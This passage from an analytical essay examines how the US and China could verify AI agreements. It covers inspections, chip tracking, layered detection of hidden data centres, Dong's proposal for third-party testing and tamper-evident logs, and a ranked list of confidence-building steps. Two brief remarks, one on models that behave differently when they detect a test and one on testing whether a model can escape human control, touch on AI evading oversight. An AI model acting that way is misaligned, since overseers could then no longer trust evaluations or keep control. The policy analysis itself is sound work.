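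The 16% figure depends on the rival believing that the equipment leaks as little as its makers claim. If a sincere government were suspicious enough to accept only half the time, a refusal would lower the receiver's confidence to just 32%. Testing the equipment jointly would therefore make a later refusal more informative. Daley wants any monitoring system to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state.

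When a government refuses an inspection proposal, its next step is also useful evidence. If it is worried about its secrets, it can propose another way to get the same information, such as a different device or a neutral laboratory. A government that rejects every design and offers no alternative probably doesn't want anyone to have that information. Even so, it may not be using cooperation as cover, because a government interested only in preventing accidents might also prefer to keep its training plans private.

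The government asking for inspection may not be sincere either. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley, following the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to tolerate and did not come from seismology. Opponents of a treaty can always describe one more way to cheat and demand more access until the other side refuses. One test is whether the government making the demand would accept the same inspections at home. American AI companies might be as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors as Pfizer was to admit Russian ones.

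### Looking for undeclared systems

Even a perfect inspection of every declared data centre would not reveal one that a country had left off the list. Satellites might spot a large new building with its own power supply, but a government could put the chips underground or spread a training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, over searching for secret data centres.

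MIRI, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that relies on inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips and could demand to see suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could expose sensitive information and would give up America's lead in AI.

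Following chips works well for those that inspectors already know about. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A fairly small sample would probably reveal the theft of enough chips for a large project. But the sample includes only registered chips, so it would miss any that a country had smuggled in before the register began or made in an undeclared factory.

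To find suspicious sites, AI inspectors would depend heavily on spies. Nuclear inspectors already rely on tips that national intelligence agencies give them voluntarily, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. The inspected country may then suspect that its rival is using the inspectors to get into buildings that the rival's spies could not enter.

Baker and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evidence at once. They describe six, which they call layers:

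- security features built into the chips
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They describe the layers as largely independent, and finding nothing is much stronger evidence against a hidden cluster if that is true. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster, and that chip records, whistleblowers and spies would each miss it 40% of the time. If their failures are independent and all three find nothing, the chance of a hidden cluster falls to 1.6%. If anything that fools one would fool all three, it falls only to 9%. A closed state with strong counterintelligence might be able to hide a cluster from all three, as the Soviet Union nearly did with its biological weapons.

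Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative". Even a sincere government therefore cannot meet a rival's demand to prove that it has no hidden project. Inspections should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent anything.

A chip count is also a poorer measure of AI capability than a missile count is of a nuclear arsenal. AI Frontiers notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing than they expected. The National Institute for Public Policy goes further and argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap, and that slowing everyone else down would favour China. DeepSeek's example is a good reason to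 revise any computing limit often. But the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of chips, so inspectors could learn a lot from the chips about what a rival was attempting.

### Proof and promises

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) gives a Chinese view of why the two governments distrust each other on AI safety. Dong Ting is an associate professor at CISS at Tsinghua University.

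Dong's main example is Mythos, the Anthropic model that pushed both governments towards talks in 2026. An American company built it, American institutions largely wrote the standards that classed it as dangerous, and outsiders could not easily tell who had judged it safe to release. Anthropic gave early access to selected institutions, and Dong thinks geopolitics influenced the selection more than safety records did. Dong accepts that models like this pose real risks. But when Washington describes a risk in the same words it uses to justify shutting out a competitor, Beijing has trouble telling which purpose the words serve.

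Washington objects instead that a Chinese pledge offers little reassurance, "however sincere it may be", if nobody outside China can check it. Dong argues that this objection and Beijing's distrust of the judges reinforce each other.

Other Chinese writers also see American requests for information as one-sided. Fudan University examined a US rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need Washington's approval before seeking an export licence. Applicants would have to disclose sensitive commercial details, including the data centre's purpose. Fudan describes this as largely one-way transparency.

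Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, although governments often say the reverse. Dong cites Cold War arms control, which used seismic stations, satellites and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other. For AI, Dong proposes that third parties run repeatable tests of a model's most dangerous abilities before release, and that systems keep tamper-evident records of their actions after release. Cryptography could let an outsider confirm these records without seeing the model. Because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, the checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

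The diagnosis is persuasive, and the demand for jointly designed tests addresses both Beijing's and Washington's complaints. Dong is probably too confident about the technology. If the hardware is secure, a cryptographic record can show what happened on a computer in the system, but it cannot rule out computers outside the system.

Dong's scheme is also mainly about whether a model is safe to release. A government could pass every such test and still build as fast as possible, so accepting the scheme would be better evidence of narrow cooperation than of trust-building. The scheme comes from an academic's article and doesn't commit Beijing to anything. Beijing would give up more if it let outsiders test an unreleased Chinese model, and Washington would give up more if it let Chinese scientists help choose the tests for closed American models.

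### Ranking the first steps

The table ranks some smaller steps, from best to worst, by how well they would distinguish a sincere government from one seeking cover. The ranking is based on judgement.

| Step | Would a government seeking cover take it? | Tried between the two governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal visits to data centres that the visitor picks at short notice | Rarely, if it had something to hide | No public case |
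| Prompt reports of its own serious AI incidents | It might report only those likely to leak anyway | Channel agreed in September 2026, but no public report of its use |
| Joint trials of monitoring equipment on a working cluster | Possibly, to gain time | No public case, though private pilots exist |
| Visits to a data centre that the host picks | Probably | No public case |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Almost certainly | Proposed for the official dialogue, but no public exchange yet |

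Sharing test methods comes last because it requires so little that a government seeking cover would readily agree to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends exchanging ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Brookings suggests regular exchanges of this kind, without negotiations, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, proposes exchanging verification experts and beginning the technical work even if an agreement looks unlikely. These proposals are still sensible because later inspections might depend on them.

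How much a visit reveals depends on who picks the site. A host that picks the site can tidy one building and keep its secret work in another. The Soviet visits of the 1980s had this weakness. Even one short-notice visit a year to a site the visitors choose would reveal more than several guided tours, because a government with a hidden project could not be sure which building to clean up.

Unlike the other steps, some incident reports can be checked later without inspectors. Suppose journalists uncover three serious Chinese incidents, and Beijing had already reported all three to Washington. If a sincere government reports each incident with probability 0.8 and one seeking cover does so with probability 0.4, three independent reports would raise confidence in Beijing's sincerity from 40% to 84%. But if a government seeking cover reports the incidents it expects to leak, its probability of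 reporting each of these three might be 0.7, and confidence would rise only to 50%. Reports of incidents that would never have leaked are better evidence, especially when they reveal a weakness in the sender's best model.

Joint trials could build trust or serve as cover. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty, and Daley warns that developing methods for AI cannot take that long. A government seeking cover might like a research project with no end date, since it could point to the project whenever someone asked for inspections. A trial is more convincing if the government attaches the inspection equipment to a cluster its own laboratories are using and agrees on a date for publishing what the equipment missed.

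A government interested only in narrow cooperation could take most of these steps. Asking about its next large training run, which a racing government would want to hide, is a better test of whether it might accept limits. Daley considers an agreement in which each country declares such runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. Both could keep building because the agreement sets no cap, but neither could surprise the other with a sudden jump in capability. A government that expected a lasting advantage from such a jump would have a strong reason to refuse. This applies to the United States at least as much as to China, because the leader has more to lose by giving warning.
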